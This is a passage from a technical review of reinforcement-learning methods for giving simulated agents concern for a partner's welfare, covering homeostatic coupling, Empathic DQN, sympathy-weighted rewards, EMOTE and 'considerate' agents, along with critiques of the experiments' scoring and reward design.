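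The actor has access to both its own energy and its own expression, so it learns to reverse this mapping by training a second network, the self-decoder, to predict energy from expression. It then applies the decoder to the partner's expression and uses the result to estimate the partner's drive. In the coupled conditions, this estimate replaces the true drive in the formula, with w still at 0.5.

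Yoshida and Man also gave the actor either the partner's raw expression or the energy decoded from it, and left some decoders untrained as a check. The table gives the average number of steps both agents survived in the grid over 20 runs, with 95% confidence intervals. The affective condition has one figure per decoder because its actor does not separately observe the partner.

| Decoder and observation | Cognitive | Affective | Full |
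|---|---|---|---|
| Trained; sees raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 2,147 ± 558 | 2,625 ± 499 |
| Trained; sees decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | | 2,812 ± 368 |
| Untrained; sees raw expression | 368 ± 31 | 1,628 ± 795 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Untrained; sees decoded energy | 295 ± 26 | | 1,182 ± 791 |

In the cognitive condition, partners survived around 350 steps, about as long as they would with no help. An unfed partner starts at zero, loses 0.003 per step and reaches −1 after about 333 steps, so these scores are not evidence that the agent helped even a little. With a trained decoder, coupling multiplied survival by at least six. Adding observation to coupling raised the average further, but the intervals for the affective and full conditions overlap, so this experiment gives only weak evidence that seeing the partner's need added to the effect of coupling.

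Actors with untrained decoders also kept their partners alive for over 1,000 steps on average. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and did not see it in the EAT/PASS game. They suggest that it is related to energy being a continuous variable, and call for more experiments.

A possible explanation is that an untrained decoder's estimate still depends on the partner's real energy, even though the estimate is wrong. If the estimated drive happens to be lowest at some energy between −1 and 1, the actor will earn reward by holding the partner near that level, and the partner will survive even if another level would be healthier. With other random weights, the estimate may give the actor no reason to feed the partner, or a reason to overfeed it. That would fit the very wide intervals, which suggest that some runs lasted a long time and others failed early.

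The trained decoder works because both agents express hunger in the same way, so a partner from another "species" could mislead it. An actor that always keeps itself well fed would also collect few examples of what severe hunger looks like. An actor that relies on expressions could be satisfied by anything that made the partner look fed. Keramati and Gutkin discuss a similar weakness in animals, which they think estimate a food's benefit from its taste and are therefore attracted to saccharin, even though it doesn't nourish them. In these worlds, only food makes the partner look fed, so the actor can't improve the expression while leaving the partner hungry.

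### When the partner's death ends the game

In all three of Yoshida and Man's worlds, the game ends for the actor if the partner dies. With a different reward, a selfish actor could learn to help because of this rule alone. Learning algorithms usually count any reward after the end of a game as zero. An actor that earns 1 point for each turn it is full would lose its future points if the partner starved, so it would feed the partner to keep the game going.

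If each turn brings a loss, the actor instead gains by ending the game early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these two effects survival bias and termination bias. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) warns that users who don't know about such biases can introduce them by accident. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two tiny test worlds for detecting them and notes that scores are misleadingly high when the bias favours the intended behaviour. A test of care scored by joint survival is open to this error.

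The EAT/PASS rules are simple enough that we can calculate the size of the effect. The next table compares the expected total discounted rewards when the actor always eats and when it passes whenever it is full and the partner is hungry. Both agents start full, γ is 0.99, and the game ends on the partner's tenth hungry turn in a row.

| What the actor receives each turn | Always eats | Feeds the hungry partner |
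|---|---|---|
| 1 point if it is full, no coupling | 17 | 99 |
| Minus the coupled drive, w = 0.5 | −14 | −24 |
| The fall in its own drive, no coupling | 0 | −0.03 |
| The fall in the coupled drive, w = 0.5 | −1.35 | −0.16 |

In the first row, an actor with no concern for its partner earns a very large reward by feeding it. In the second, the actor's reward includes its partner's hunger, but the actor does better by letting the partner starve, because the partner's death ends a long series of small losses. An experimenter who looked only at whether the partner survived would wrongly conclude that the first actor was designed to care about its partner and the second was not.

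Yoshida and Man used the reward in the last two rows. A selfish actor that is already full has no drive to reduce, so it gets no more reward however long the game lasts, and helping slightly reduces its reward. An actor with the coupling loses more by letting the partner go hungry than by feeding it. Drive-reduction rewards therefore remove most of the selfish incentive to keep the game running, though a hungry actor can still have a little, because it would lose the chance to eat if the game ended. So this objection applies less to Yoshida and Man's results than their scoring by survival time suggests.

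This works only if the total includes the drive in the final state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual rule for rewards designed to leave the best policy unchanged, which is to set the underlying quantity to zero in the final state. Applying this rule to the coupled drive would cancel the partner's hunger when it died and give the actor a reward of about 1.5 for letting it die.

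### A switch point, a corridor and a partner that nobody saves

Yoshida and Man tested only one coupling weight, 0.5. Their experiments show that this weight is enough to produce sharing, but not at what weight sharing starts. In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) varied the weight, written λ, and replaced the trained network with a hand-built controller that doesn't learn. The controller simulates the results of possible action sequences and picks the sequence with the best score.

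The score depends only on the actor's own predicted internal state. At each step the controller calculates how far the actor's energy is below its set point and adds λ times the partner's shortfall. This sum, called the coupled distress, is an input to three variables, which represent the actor's valence (how good or bad it feels), arousal (how agitated it is), and "body-budget error". Valence raises the score, and the other two lower it.

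In the simplest test, the actor has one item of food and decides once whether to eat it or pass it to the partner. The actor's energy starts at 0.55 and the partner's at 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1. An exact calculation shows that the actor switches from eating to passing when the coupling, λ, is about 0.91. With no coupling, the actor eats and ends at 0.79, while the partner ends at 0.19. With λ at 0.95, the actor passes the food and ends at 0.54, while the partner ends at 0.44. Compared with eating, passing leaves the actor with 0.25 less energy and the partner with 0.25 more.

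Sanyal also breaks down the decision. Without coupling, passing scores 0.400 below eating, mostly because of a valence loss of 0.500. At a λ of 0.95, that loss falls to 0.100 and passing scores 0.077 above eating. Passing also reduces arousal, which counts in its favour in both cases but is not enough by itself to change the choice.

The second test is a corridor with food at the left end, the partner at the right end and a hazard in the middle, where the actor starts. To help, the actor must fetch the food, carry it past the hazard and hand it over. It plans ten steps ahead in an 18-step game. The actor eats the food when there is no coupling, but with coupling it delivers the food at step 9, near the limit of its planning. This lowers the actor's final energy from 0.745 to 0.605 and raises the partner's from 0.02 to 0.27. Sanyal counts this as a rescue because the partner ends above its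 starting energy, although its energy is still low.

The game continues if the partner dies, so the actor cannot be helping merely to prolong it. Nothing in these worlds is random, and 64 repetitions with different random seeds gave identical results, so the 100% helping rates describe a single course of events in each condition.

Sanyal then damaged selected parts of the controller, a procedure called a "lesion" in brain research. Turning off the coupling stopped the helping in both worlds. So did feeding the coupling an incorrect value for the partner's energy, which shows that not just any extra number would make the actor help. A sham lesion, which left the coupling intact, changed nothing. The false-signal result is consistent with Yoshida and Man's untrained decoders, which still responded to the partner's real energy, though in a distorted way.

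In the corridor, Sanyal also tested three metabolic loads, which set how much energy living and moving use and how much food provides. At the lowest load, the actor helped at every positive λ tested, from 0.25 to 1. Stronger coupling wasn't always better, since the actor's own loss rose sharply at the highest value. At the medium and high loads, the actor didn't help at any λ.

The corridor actor helps at 0.25, while the single-decision actor needs 0.91. Sanyal attributes this to differences in layout, planning horizon and energy use, and the EAT/PASS arithmetic gives a similar reason to expect it. The switch point depends on the actor's situation, so 0.91 is not a general threshold for caring.

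Sanyal interprets the failures under heavier load as a limit on what is feasible. That is plausible, but a helping rate of zero could also mean that a rescue was possible and the planner scored it too low. A simple check would be to script an actor that goes straight to the food and delivers it, whatever the effect on itself. If the partner still gained nothing, no actor could have saved it, whatever its motive, and the world couldn't be used to compare actors that care with actors that don't. Yoshida and Man's grid, with its 64 spare steps in every 100, doesn't have this problem.

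### Is coupling a welfare reward under another name?

A sceptic can say that both studies paid the actor to look after its partner and then found that it did. For Yoshida and Man the algebra supports the sceptic. Because the coupled drive is a sum, a fall in it splits into two parts:

reward = β × (fall in D_self) + w × β × (fall in D_partner),

where β is a fixed scale. The second part is a bonus for improving the partner's condition, worth half as much as the same improvement in the actor. A designer who had never heard of homeostasis could have written the same reward and trained the same actor.

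Sanyal anticipates the objection and replies that the controller has no separate term for the partner's welfare. The partner's hunger disturbs the actor's regulation of itself before any planning, and cutting that connection stops the helping without changing the planner. But the body-budget error in the score is the coupled distress itself, weighted by −0.4. The score therefore contains −0.4 × λ × (the partner's shortfall), which at a λ of 0.95 is a penalty of 0.38 per unit of shortfall. That is a partner-welfare term, even if the variable is named after the actor's body. The lesions can't settle the matter, because deleting an openly labelled welfare bonus would also stop the helping and leave the planner intact.

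Sanyal's coupling differs from an ordinary bonus for the partner's welfare because it also changes the actor's estimate of its own energy. In the update equations, a hungrier partner lowers the energy the actor predicts for itself. The actor's real energy then looks better than predicted, so its estimate goes up. Coupling could also differ from a bonus under Keramati and Gutkin's general formula, which combines several needs so that one strong need reduces the reward for satisfying another, as hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. If a designer added the partner's energy to that formula as another need, the actor's own hunger would reduce its reward for the partner's meal, which a fixed bonus cannot do. Both designs put the partner's welfare into the objective, but they would predict different behaviour, and an experiment could tell them apart.

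The comparison with actors that merely observe their partner is weaker in Sanyal's study than in Yoshida and Man's. Sanyal's cognitive condition sets λ to zero, which, as the paper acknowledges, removes the only path from the partner's energy to the score. Information about the partner's energy therefore can't lead that actor to help in any environment. Yoshida and Man's cognitive actor receives the partner's energy as an input to a network that learns, and could have used it if feeding the partner had ever raised its own reward, but feeding never did so in the EAT/PASS game.

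## Building a world where one agent can hurt another

A food game tests whether an actor will give something up to help its partner. To test whether it will refrain from harm, the designer needs a world where harm is possible, avoidable and tempting. An actor that cannot hurt its partner gets a perfect score for avoiding harm, whatever it has learned. If it cannot do its own task without hurting the partner, a bad score is no evidence about its motives. In *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022) explicitly assume that at least one policy completes the actor's task while sparing or helping the other agent, even if another policy gets more reward.

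Harm must also benefit the agent that causes it, or a selfish agent will avoid it too. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025), two agents cross a 64-by-64 grid, and each gets a large penalty for colliding with the other. Both have a selfish reason to keep apart, so their avoidance would not be evidence that they care about each other.

### A robot that gains by hurting a cat

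*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes a world that meets all three conditions. A robot shares a grid with a cat that wanders at random. The robot gets 1 point for every step it stays uninjured, up to 500 steps. When the two collide, the one above or to the right injures the other. The game ends if the robot is injured. If the cat is injured, it leaves, and because it was the only danger, the robot can then collect points safely.

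Bussmann and colleagues wanted the robot to spare the cat without a rule against hurting cats. They started from the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate Q-values, and added a second network. The original network still learns the robot's selfish Q-values, but the new one, Q_emp, chooses its actions. After each step, the program constructs an imaginary state in which the robot and the cat have swapped places. It then uses the selfish network to estimate how much the robot could earn from the cat's position, and treats the answer as the cat's welfare. Training moves Q_emp towards the target

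β × [r + γ max Q(s′)] + (1 − β) × γ max Q(s′ swapped),

where r is the robot's reward, s′ is the state after its action, and max Q is the highest Q-value available in a state. The selfishness weight β is the share given to the robot's own value. At 1 the robot is an ordinary DQN agent, and at 0 only the cat's estimated value counts.

A harmed cat has no position for the robot to swap into, and the published algorithm has no separate rule for this case. The natural choice is to give the cat a future value of zero, as learning algorithms do for the robot when its own game ends. A careless programmer could get the opposite result by using the value the robot would expect in the cat's old square with nobody else around. The robot has learned to value an empty room most, so the algorithm would treat removing the cat as a benefit to the cat.

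Suppose γ is 0.9, and the robot expects 10 points when alone and 8 when it shares the room, from either position. If it strikes the cat, its own part of the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and the cat's part is 0. If it steps aside, the parts are 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 and 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. A wholly selfish robot compares 10 with 8.2 and strikes. A robot with β at 0.5 compares 5 with 7.7 and steps aside. In this example, the robot spares the cat whenever β is below 0.8.

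The robot learns for itself which positions are dangerous and how bad an injury would be, but the designers built in its concern by supplying the swap and the weight. The robot also needs to have been in danger itself. Rats that had never been shocked did not avoid the harmful lever, and a robot that had never met a dangerous cat would likewise have no injury to project.

On average over five runs, the more selfish robots survived longer and hurt the cat more often. Hurting the cat helped them survive, since a robot that got rid of it no longer faced a threat. The less selfish robots learned more slowly, but eventually survived without hurting the cat. Measuring only survival would have ranked the most harmful robots highest.

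The formula may have made survival harder for the less selfish robots in another way. The selfish network estimates the reward a trained robot could get in the cat's position, including by striking first, although the real cat moves at random. The estimate is therefore higher when the cat can injure the robot, and a robot that gives this estimate a large weight has some incentive to leave the cat there.

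### What a hard-coded penalty can do

Bussmann and colleagues also trained a plain DQN robot with a penalty of 100 points for harming the cat, and it too did less harm. The robot would find it hard to gain enough by removing the cat to outweigh this penalty. With γ at 0.99, for example, a robot that never stopped working would earn a discounted total of only 100, the same as the penalty.

A penalty is the simpler solution when the designer knows which harm to forbid. Empathic DQN should have the advantage with harms that the designer did not list, provided the robot has suffered them itself. The cat experiment does not test this advantage, because the penalty already covers the only harm in it. A better comparison would keep the same penalty but add a second hazard, such as a hot surface that the robot learns to avoid and could push the cat onto. The penalised robot would have no reason to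 keep the cat off that surface.

### Sharing batteries

In the second world, a robot and a randomly moving human collect nine batteries. The first battery an agent collects is worth 1 point to it, the second 0.9, the third 0.8, and so on. The robot can therefore hurt the human by hoarding batteries that the human would value more. Bussmann and colleagues measured how evenly the two shared with

equality = 2 × (the smaller total reward) / (the sum of both rewards).

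The formula gives the following scores for some possible outcomes.

| Batteries (robot–human) | Robot's reward | Human's reward | Sum | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 5.4 | 0 | 5.4 | 0 |
| 6–3 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.75 |
| 5–4 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 7.4 | 0.92 |
| 3–6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.75 |
| 1–1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The equality score is perfect when the robot and the human have one battery each and seven lie unused, although both would be much better off with a 5–4 split. The score is also the same whether the robot takes twice as many batteries as the human or half as many. An experimenter therefore has to report both rewards alongside the score.

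Over five runs, robots with lower selfishness weights collected fewer batteries. Equality was highest at a weight of 0.5. Wholly selfish robots hoarded, and those with a weight of 0.25 ended with fewer batteries than the human. The human may not find a battery that the robot leaves, but the swap doesn't account for this because it treats the human as being as good at collecting as the robot.

For comparison, Bussmann and colleagues trained a plain DQN robot and multiplied its reward by the current equality score. As a side effect of this hard-coded incentive, the robot gets no reward for collecting batteries until the human happens to find one, because equality is zero until then.

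### When the other agent wants something else

The swap in both worlds requires more knowledge than a real robot would have. The program identifies the other agent, exchanges the two positions and draws what the robot would see from its new position, even when the other agent is out of the robot's sight. Bussmann and colleagues coded these steps by hand and hope that a robot could eventually learn them.

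Even a perfect swap would mislead a robot whose partner had different needs. A robot may earn reward by plugging itself into a wall socket, which is no use to a cat. Bussmann and colleagues suggest projecting only negative rewards, following the rule that you should not do to others what you would not want done to yourself. This would prevent some unwanted favours, but the robot would no longer have a reason to share batteries, and it would still miss harms that only the cat can suffer. EMOTE, a later method, uses the other agent's behaviour to learn how to translate that agent's situation into one the acting agent can evaluate.

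Senadeera and colleagues instead infer what the other agent wants from what it does, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. They give both agents the same list of events that might matter, such as eating a pellet or being caught. The designer sets what each event is worth to the actor, while the algorithm estimates what it is worth to the partner. The actor's reward is then

β × (own reward) + (1 − β) × L × (partner's inferred reward),

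where L puts the two sets of rewards on a similar scale. Here β varies with the situation:

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−cρ)).

The program calculates ρ by subtracting the actor's expected future reward after an action from the partner's, then dividing by the largest gap any available action could have produced. If an action leaves the partner much worse off than the actor, ρ is negative and the partner's reward counts for more. If the partner would gain and the actor would suffer badly, the actor's reward counts for more. The designer chooses c, which controls how sharply β responds.

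An agent that gives its partner's welfare a fixed weight can be exploited. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), pairs of simulated agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Two agents that each gave the partner's welfare a weight of 0.6 settled into mutual cooperation. When paired with a selfish partner, such an agent kept cooperating while the partner defected, and ended each round about 5 points behind on average.

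Senadeera and colleagues tested the varying weight in the arcade game Pacman, where each agent can harm the other. The actor, Pacman, gets 10 points for each pellet and 100 for eating them all, and loses 500 if the ghost catches it. The ghost pursues Pacman 80% of the time and moves at random otherwise. After eating a power pellet, Pacman can attack the ghost, which sends it back to its starting point and earns Pacman 50 points, as much as five ordinary pellets. Pacman can win without attacking.

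The sympathetic Pacman attacked less often than the selfish one on all three maps, and it also won more games and earned more reward. Senadeera and colleagues suspect that its policy was easier to learn, since it could always avoid the ghost, whether or not a power pellet was active. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the comparison. A selfish Pacman playing optimally would earn at least as much of its own reward as a sympathetic one, so the selfish agent had not learned to play as well as it could. Some of the drop in attacks may be due to the simpler policy.

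The inferred rewards are also hard to interpret. On the smallest map, the algorithm estimated that being attacked was worth −290 to the ghost, but an ordinary step was worth −257. On the next map, it rated a step as worse than an attack. The ghost follows a script, so it has no real reward to compare these numbers with.

With c at 1, β averaged 0.27 when Pacman attacked the ghost and 0.86 when the ghost caught Pacman. The formula should give the low value in the first case, because Pacman has to count the ghost's loss heavily. The value of 0.86 is higher than the formula should allow, since ρ is meant to stay between −1 and 1, which keeps β between 0.27 and 0.73. Senadeera and colleagues note that the limits on ρ hold only if the program predicts the results of the available actions well. The program probably underestimated how bad some of those actions would be for Pacman.

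They also built two grids in which the actor can harm its partner by neglecting it. Each agent collects pellets of its own colour, and only the actor can open a door, losing 1 point when it does. The door shuts in the partner in one grid and one of the partner's pellets in the other. The selfish actor had no reason to open the door. The sympathetic actor usually finished its own task and opened the door, though somewhat less often in the second grid, where the partner benefited only once it reached the pellet.

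Some fixed values of β also worked well in Pacman, so the results from that game don't show that the weight has to vary. Senadeera and colleagues claim that letting it vary means the designer doesn't have to find the right value beforehand. But the designer still has to choose c, and in the door grids a larger c made the actor open the door more often and finish its own task less often.

### Protecting what others can do later

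Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, give the actor information about the other agents' values instead of asking it to project or infer them. The actor finishes its task first, and others then use the environment it leaves behind. Its reward for the final step is

α₁ × (own reward) + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(final state).

Each V is a possible value function for a later user, and P(V) is the probability that it is the right one. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the actor's own reward and the others' future, respectively. On earlier steps, the actor receives only its own reward, multiplied by α₁.

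They compared this reward with two others in a shared kitchen where every action subtracts 1 point. One actor considered only its own task. Another used a method based on later work by Krakovna and colleagues and imagined itself as the next user. The table lists the extra steps for the actor, then for the real next user.

| Kitchen task | Considers only its own task | Imagines itself as the next user | Considers the real next user |
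|---|---|---|---|
| Make a salad | 0, cannot finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Cook with peanuts | 0, cannot finish | 1, cannot finish | 2, 0 |
| Use the salt | 0, cannot finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Leave the oven ready for cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the salad task, both of the more considerate actors take one step to close the fridge so that the remaining food does not spoil. In the peanut and salt tasks, an actor can cause problems when it assumes others share its needs. An actor without allergies wipes the kitchen but does not disinfect it, so the next user, who is allergic, cannot cook. A tall actor puts the salt on a high shelf that a shorter person takes longer to reach. In the cookie task, the actor turns on the oven and saves the next user two steps of preheating.

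The preprint of *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) tests two agents working at the same time, an actor and a scripted partner, in a workshop where both need the only key. With α₁ at 1 and α₂ close to zero, the actor leaves with the key and scores −24, while the partner scores −123. Returning the key lowers the actor's score by 1 point and raises the partner's by 90, so the actor returns it once α₂ passes 1/90, or about 0.011. Letting the partner use the key first lowers the actor's score by another 8 points and raises the partner's by 8, so the actor does this once α₂ passes 1. Both thresholds follow the earlier rule for a coupling weight.

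A large weight can also make the actor overprotective. In another grid, the shortest path crosses a garden, and its owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through. If the actor gives no weight to the owner's points, it crosses the garden. With a weight of 1, it takes the longer way round. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence that keeps out a third agent who comes later, forcing that agent to take the longer way. The actor builds the fence because it counts the owner's 20-point loss as 200, which is more than the 50 it gives up.

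Even a fully informed actor needs a rule for weighing one agent's interests against another's. In a grid with six agents who all want to use a doll, an actor that maximises the others' average future value leaves the doll close to most of them. An actor that maximises the lowest future value among them leaves the doll where the agent farthest from it has the shortest possible walk. An actor that gets no credit for improvements leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would harm one of the agents.

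In most of these experiments, the designers gave the actor the next user's exact value function. The actor learned how to protect the other agent's interests but did not have to learn what they were, and a wrong value function could make it do harm. Alamdari and colleagues also point out that different people's rewards may be on different scales. In a 2024 restatement, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, they suggest that a group could combine its members' values by voting. If the votes only ranked the possible outcomes, nobody would need to compare the size of one person's loss with another's.

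The actor is penalized for others' losses only when it finishes, so it may also get more reward by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if every step has a negative reward, the actor does not discount future rewards, and it can finish from any state.

### Breaking a vat to free someone

Sometimes the actor has to damage one thing to prevent harm to someone else. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid based on the story of Sima Guang, a Chinese boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The actor gets 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It can smash any vats next to it, one of which may hold a trapped human. If the actor enters a vat, it stays trapped until the game ends, which gives it some experience of the human's situation.

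Tong and colleagues did not want to assume that the human shares the actor's goal. They therefore generated random reward functions and had the actor learn a separate set of Q-values for each. Its training reward is proportional to

task reward − p × (average loss of value for the actor) + q × (average change in value for the human),

where p and q are fixed weights. Both value terms compare the action with doing nothing at that step. A trapped human can collect hardly any of the rewards scattered around the grid, so freeing the human raises most of these values, whatever the human actually wants. The method resembles that of Franzmeyer and colleagues, who kept as many states as possible within the partner's reach.

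The next table gives the share of trapped humans rescued at the end of training in four layouts, and the results when Tong and colleagues removed parts of the reward.

| Layout | Task reward only | Task and side-effect penalty | Task and human's value | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vat on the direct route | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Vat to one side | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| C-shaped room | 0.3% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
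| Rescue needs a detour | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |

In the first layout, an actor with no concern for the human rescued the human almost every time, because smashing the vat opened the shortest way to the goal. Someone who ran only this test would have mistaken that for altruism. With the side-effect penalty alone, the actor left the human trapped. The penalty was useful when there was nobody to save. In one such layout, the actor left 99.2% of vats intact with the full reward, compared with 0.7% when Tong and colleagues removed the penalty.

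Empathic DQN did well when the occupied vat was close to the actor's route and poorly when a rescue required a detour. Tong and colleagues conclude that its empathy is too weak. The formula suggests a more specific reason, which is that Q_emp evaluates the other agent's position only one step ahead. Walking towards a vat leaves the human just as trapped as before, so the early steps of a detour are worse for the actor and earn it no credit for helping. Only the last step, smashing the vat, improves the human's position, and an actor that never gets close enough never learns this. A larger weight on the human would not help much. Adding the human's gains to the reward, as Tong and colleagues do, lets ordinary learning pass the value of a rescue back to the steps that lead to it.

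### Judging others by one's own rewards

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, October 2026) returned to the idea that an agent can judge others from its own experience. Each agent learns to predict its own rewards, then applies the prediction to what the other agents observe and do, without ever seeing their rewards. The researchers tested the method in three social dilemmas, and in all three the best agents trained this way earned more as a group than selfish ones.

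In one of the games, Commons Harvest, seven agents collect apples worth 1 point each, which grow back only when other apples remain nearby. An agent can also fire a beam, which lowers its own score by 1 point and the score of any agent it hits by 50. Some agents saw the others' true rewards and had a preference called inequity aversion, meaning they lost reward whenever they were ahead of the others or behind them. They nearly stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's average total was −1,935. Because they lost reward when they were behind, they had a reason to hurt anyone who was ahead. An objective that depends on other agents' welfare can make an agent more harmful.

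Inequity-averse agents that used their own estimates kept harvesting. Tuning had also given these agents a weaker penalty for being behind, so the result does not show that estimates are safer than true rewards.

Mohamed and colleagues also tested the two weaknesses of Empathic DQN's swap. When they limited each agent's view to a 15-by-15 window, inequity-averse agents that relied on estimates of the others' future value stopped cooperating. Their reward predictions were still accurate, but they misjudged how good the others' positions were. A benevolent version that used the estimates only to adjust its policy updates kept cooperating.

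In the game Clean Up, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, which earns no reward. To test differing needs, Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth 2 points instead of 1 to two of the five agents. Agents that estimated the others' rewards from their own still shared more evenly than agents that saw the others' true rewards. But no method gave more apples to the agents that earned more from them. This is a mild version of the problem, since apples still reward every agent. The researchers acknowledge that an agent's model of its own rewards cannot cover agents whose rewards come from different events, as a robot's and a cat's would.

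## Training help when the other agent's goals are unknown

Suppose an actor earns 1 point for every battery it collects, while its partner needs water. There is one battery and one jug of water, and the actor can carry one of them to the partner. If it judges the partner's situation by its own rewards, as the place-swapping robot did with the cat, it will expect the battery to be worth 1 point to the partner and the water nothing. It will then give away the battery at a loss to itself, and the partner will stay thirsty. A larger coupling weight wouldn't help, because the actor would still be wrong about what benefits the partner.

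Researchers have tried two solutions. In one, the actor watches the partner to work out which object the partner treats the way the actor treats batteries. In the other, the actor gives the partner more options without trying to work out its goals, for instance by opening the storeroom so that the partner can fetch whatever it needs.

### Recognising water as the partner's battery

Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, who also built the sympathetic Pacman, took the first approach in *EMOTE* (2023). They expanded the work in a 2024 conference paper, also titled *EMOTE*, which presents the method as inverse reinforcement learning for "analogous" agents. Two agents are analogous if, for every feature that one values, the other values some feature to a similar degree.

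The actor first learns Q-values from its own reward in the usual way. The program also records what the partner observes and does. A second network, the Imagination Network, redraws the partner's view, and the actor's own Q-network evaluates the result. Training adjusts the redrawing until the actor's best move in the imagined scene matches the move the partner really made. If the partner walks left towards a jug, the actor would do the same only if the jug were a battery, so the network learns to draw a battery there. It minimises

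(1 − δ) × (error in predicting the partner's move) + δ × (difference between the real and the redrawn view).

The second term discourages needless changes, such as turning a wall into something else. If δ were 1, the network would change nothing, and the actor would again use its own rewards to judge the partner.

The program then works backwards from Q-values to rewards:

inferred reward = Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′).

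Suppose γ is 0.9, the jug is two steps away and there is nothing else to collect. The step that reaches the jug has a Q-value of 1 and nothing follows it, so its inferred reward is 1. The step before it has a Q-value of 0.9 and leads to a state worth 1, so its inferred reward is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. The actor infers that the partner gets a reward for reaching the water but none for walking towards it.

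EMOTE does not learn how much the partner values the water. Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A partner that walks from A to B may like B or dislike A, and multiplying all its rewards by ten would not change its route. EMOTE instead gives the water the same value as a battery. Senadeera and colleagues consider this an advantage because a designer can then add the two agents' rewards without one outweighing the other. But the common scale depends on assuming that the agents are analogous. A partner dying of thirst and one that mildly prefers water might take the same path to the jug, and the actor would treat their needs as equal when deciding how much to give up for them.

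The method also assumes that the partner follows a fixed policy, that both agents have the same possible states and actions, and that the program can access the partner's observations. Yoshida and Man's self-decoder needed a similar assumption, that both agents express hunger in the same way.

### Opening doors and sparing an opponent

Senadeera and colleagues tested EMOTE in two door games and two adversarial games, all played on a grid with coloured pellets. They used the rewards EMOTE inferred in their earlier sympathy formula, so the designers again built in the actor's concern for others, and the actor learned whom and what it applied to.

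The door games resemble the two games in the team's earlier work, with either the partner or one of the partner's pellets behind a door. The actor opens the door by stepping on a button, which earns −1, the same as an ordinary step. The actor gets 10 points for each of its own pellets and 5 more for collecting them all.

In the adversarial games, the partner can injure the actor, which costs the actor 50 points and ends the game. If the actor steps on a button, then for a while it can injure the partner instead, which earns it 10 points. Both agents collect pellets in the first of these games, but in the second the partner only tries to injure the actor.

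The table compares EMOTE with a selfish actor, the earlier sympathy method, and a version in which the researchers wrote the correct translation by hand. EMOTE redraws the partner's view either square by square or as a whole.

| Game and measure | Selfish | Earlier sympathy method | EMOTE, by square | EMOTE, whole view | Hand-written translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner shut in: door opened | 44% | 99% | 99% | 83% | 100% |
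| Partner shut in: actor wins | 80% | 93% | 93% | 92% | 93% |
| Pellet shut in: door opened | 9% | 17% | 40% | 38% | 19% |
| Pellet shut in: actor wins | 89% | 92% | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| Both collect: actor harms partner | 50% | 45% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Both collect: actor wins | 46% | 26% | 40% | 41% | 34% |
| Partner only attacks: actor harms partner | 29% | 12% | 10% | 12% | 3% |
| Partner only attacks: actor wins | 73% | 31% | 44% | 47% | 33% |

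The selfish actor opened the door for a trapped partner in 44% of games. Stepping on the button seems to carry no greater penalty than any other step, so an actor whose route crossed it had no reason to avoid it. The 44% therefore measures accidental help, and only the increase above it is evidence that the inferred rewards made a difference.

When the door shut in a pellet, EMOTE opened it about twice as often as the hand-written translation, although the margins of error overlap. Senadeera and colleagues suggest that EMOTE did better because it redrew the actor's own pellets as floor, which the actor had seen more often and could value more accurately. Part of the higher score may instead come from a mistake. In this game the network sometimes redrew the button as one of the actor's pellets, because the partner kept walking towards the door behind it. This made the button itself look valuable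 to the partner, which gave the actor an extra reason to press it.

EMOTE at least halved the harm in the first adversarial game, even though harming the partner earned points. When the actor held the advantage, the network tended to redraw the scene so that the partner held it. It had learned to match the partner's flight from an armed actor to the actor's own flight from an armed partner, a correspondence that is not visible on the board.

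Senadeera and colleagues rate the analogy as weaker in the second adversarial game, where the two agents share only the power to harm each other. EMOTE still reduced harm there, but the actor won far less often than the selfish one. The weak analogy can't be the whole reason, since the actor with the hand-written translation won even less often. An actor that spares an opponent trying to injure it is less likely to win, however well it understands that opponent.

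The analogy can fail more completely than it did in any of these games. Senadeera and colleagues expect poor results when the partner's goals are more varied than the actor's, or when the two have little in common, for example if one collects objects and the other explores. An actor that has learned only about batteries would have to represent water, shade and company as either batteries or floor. A designer might notice the problem because the network would keep mispredicting the partner's moves, but the method would still produce a set of rewards.

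Standard inverse reinforcement learning does not require the analogy, and it did almost as well as EMOTE in another game. The actor shared a grid with two partners and could remove their pellets by stepping on them on the way to its own. The selfish actor removed an average of 2.38 of the first partner's pellets and 1.66 of the second's. EMOTE reduced these averages to between 1.75 and 1.88 for the first partner and between 1.08 and 1.25 for the second. Two of the three existing methods reduced them to about 1.9 and 1.3.

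### Measuring what the partner could do

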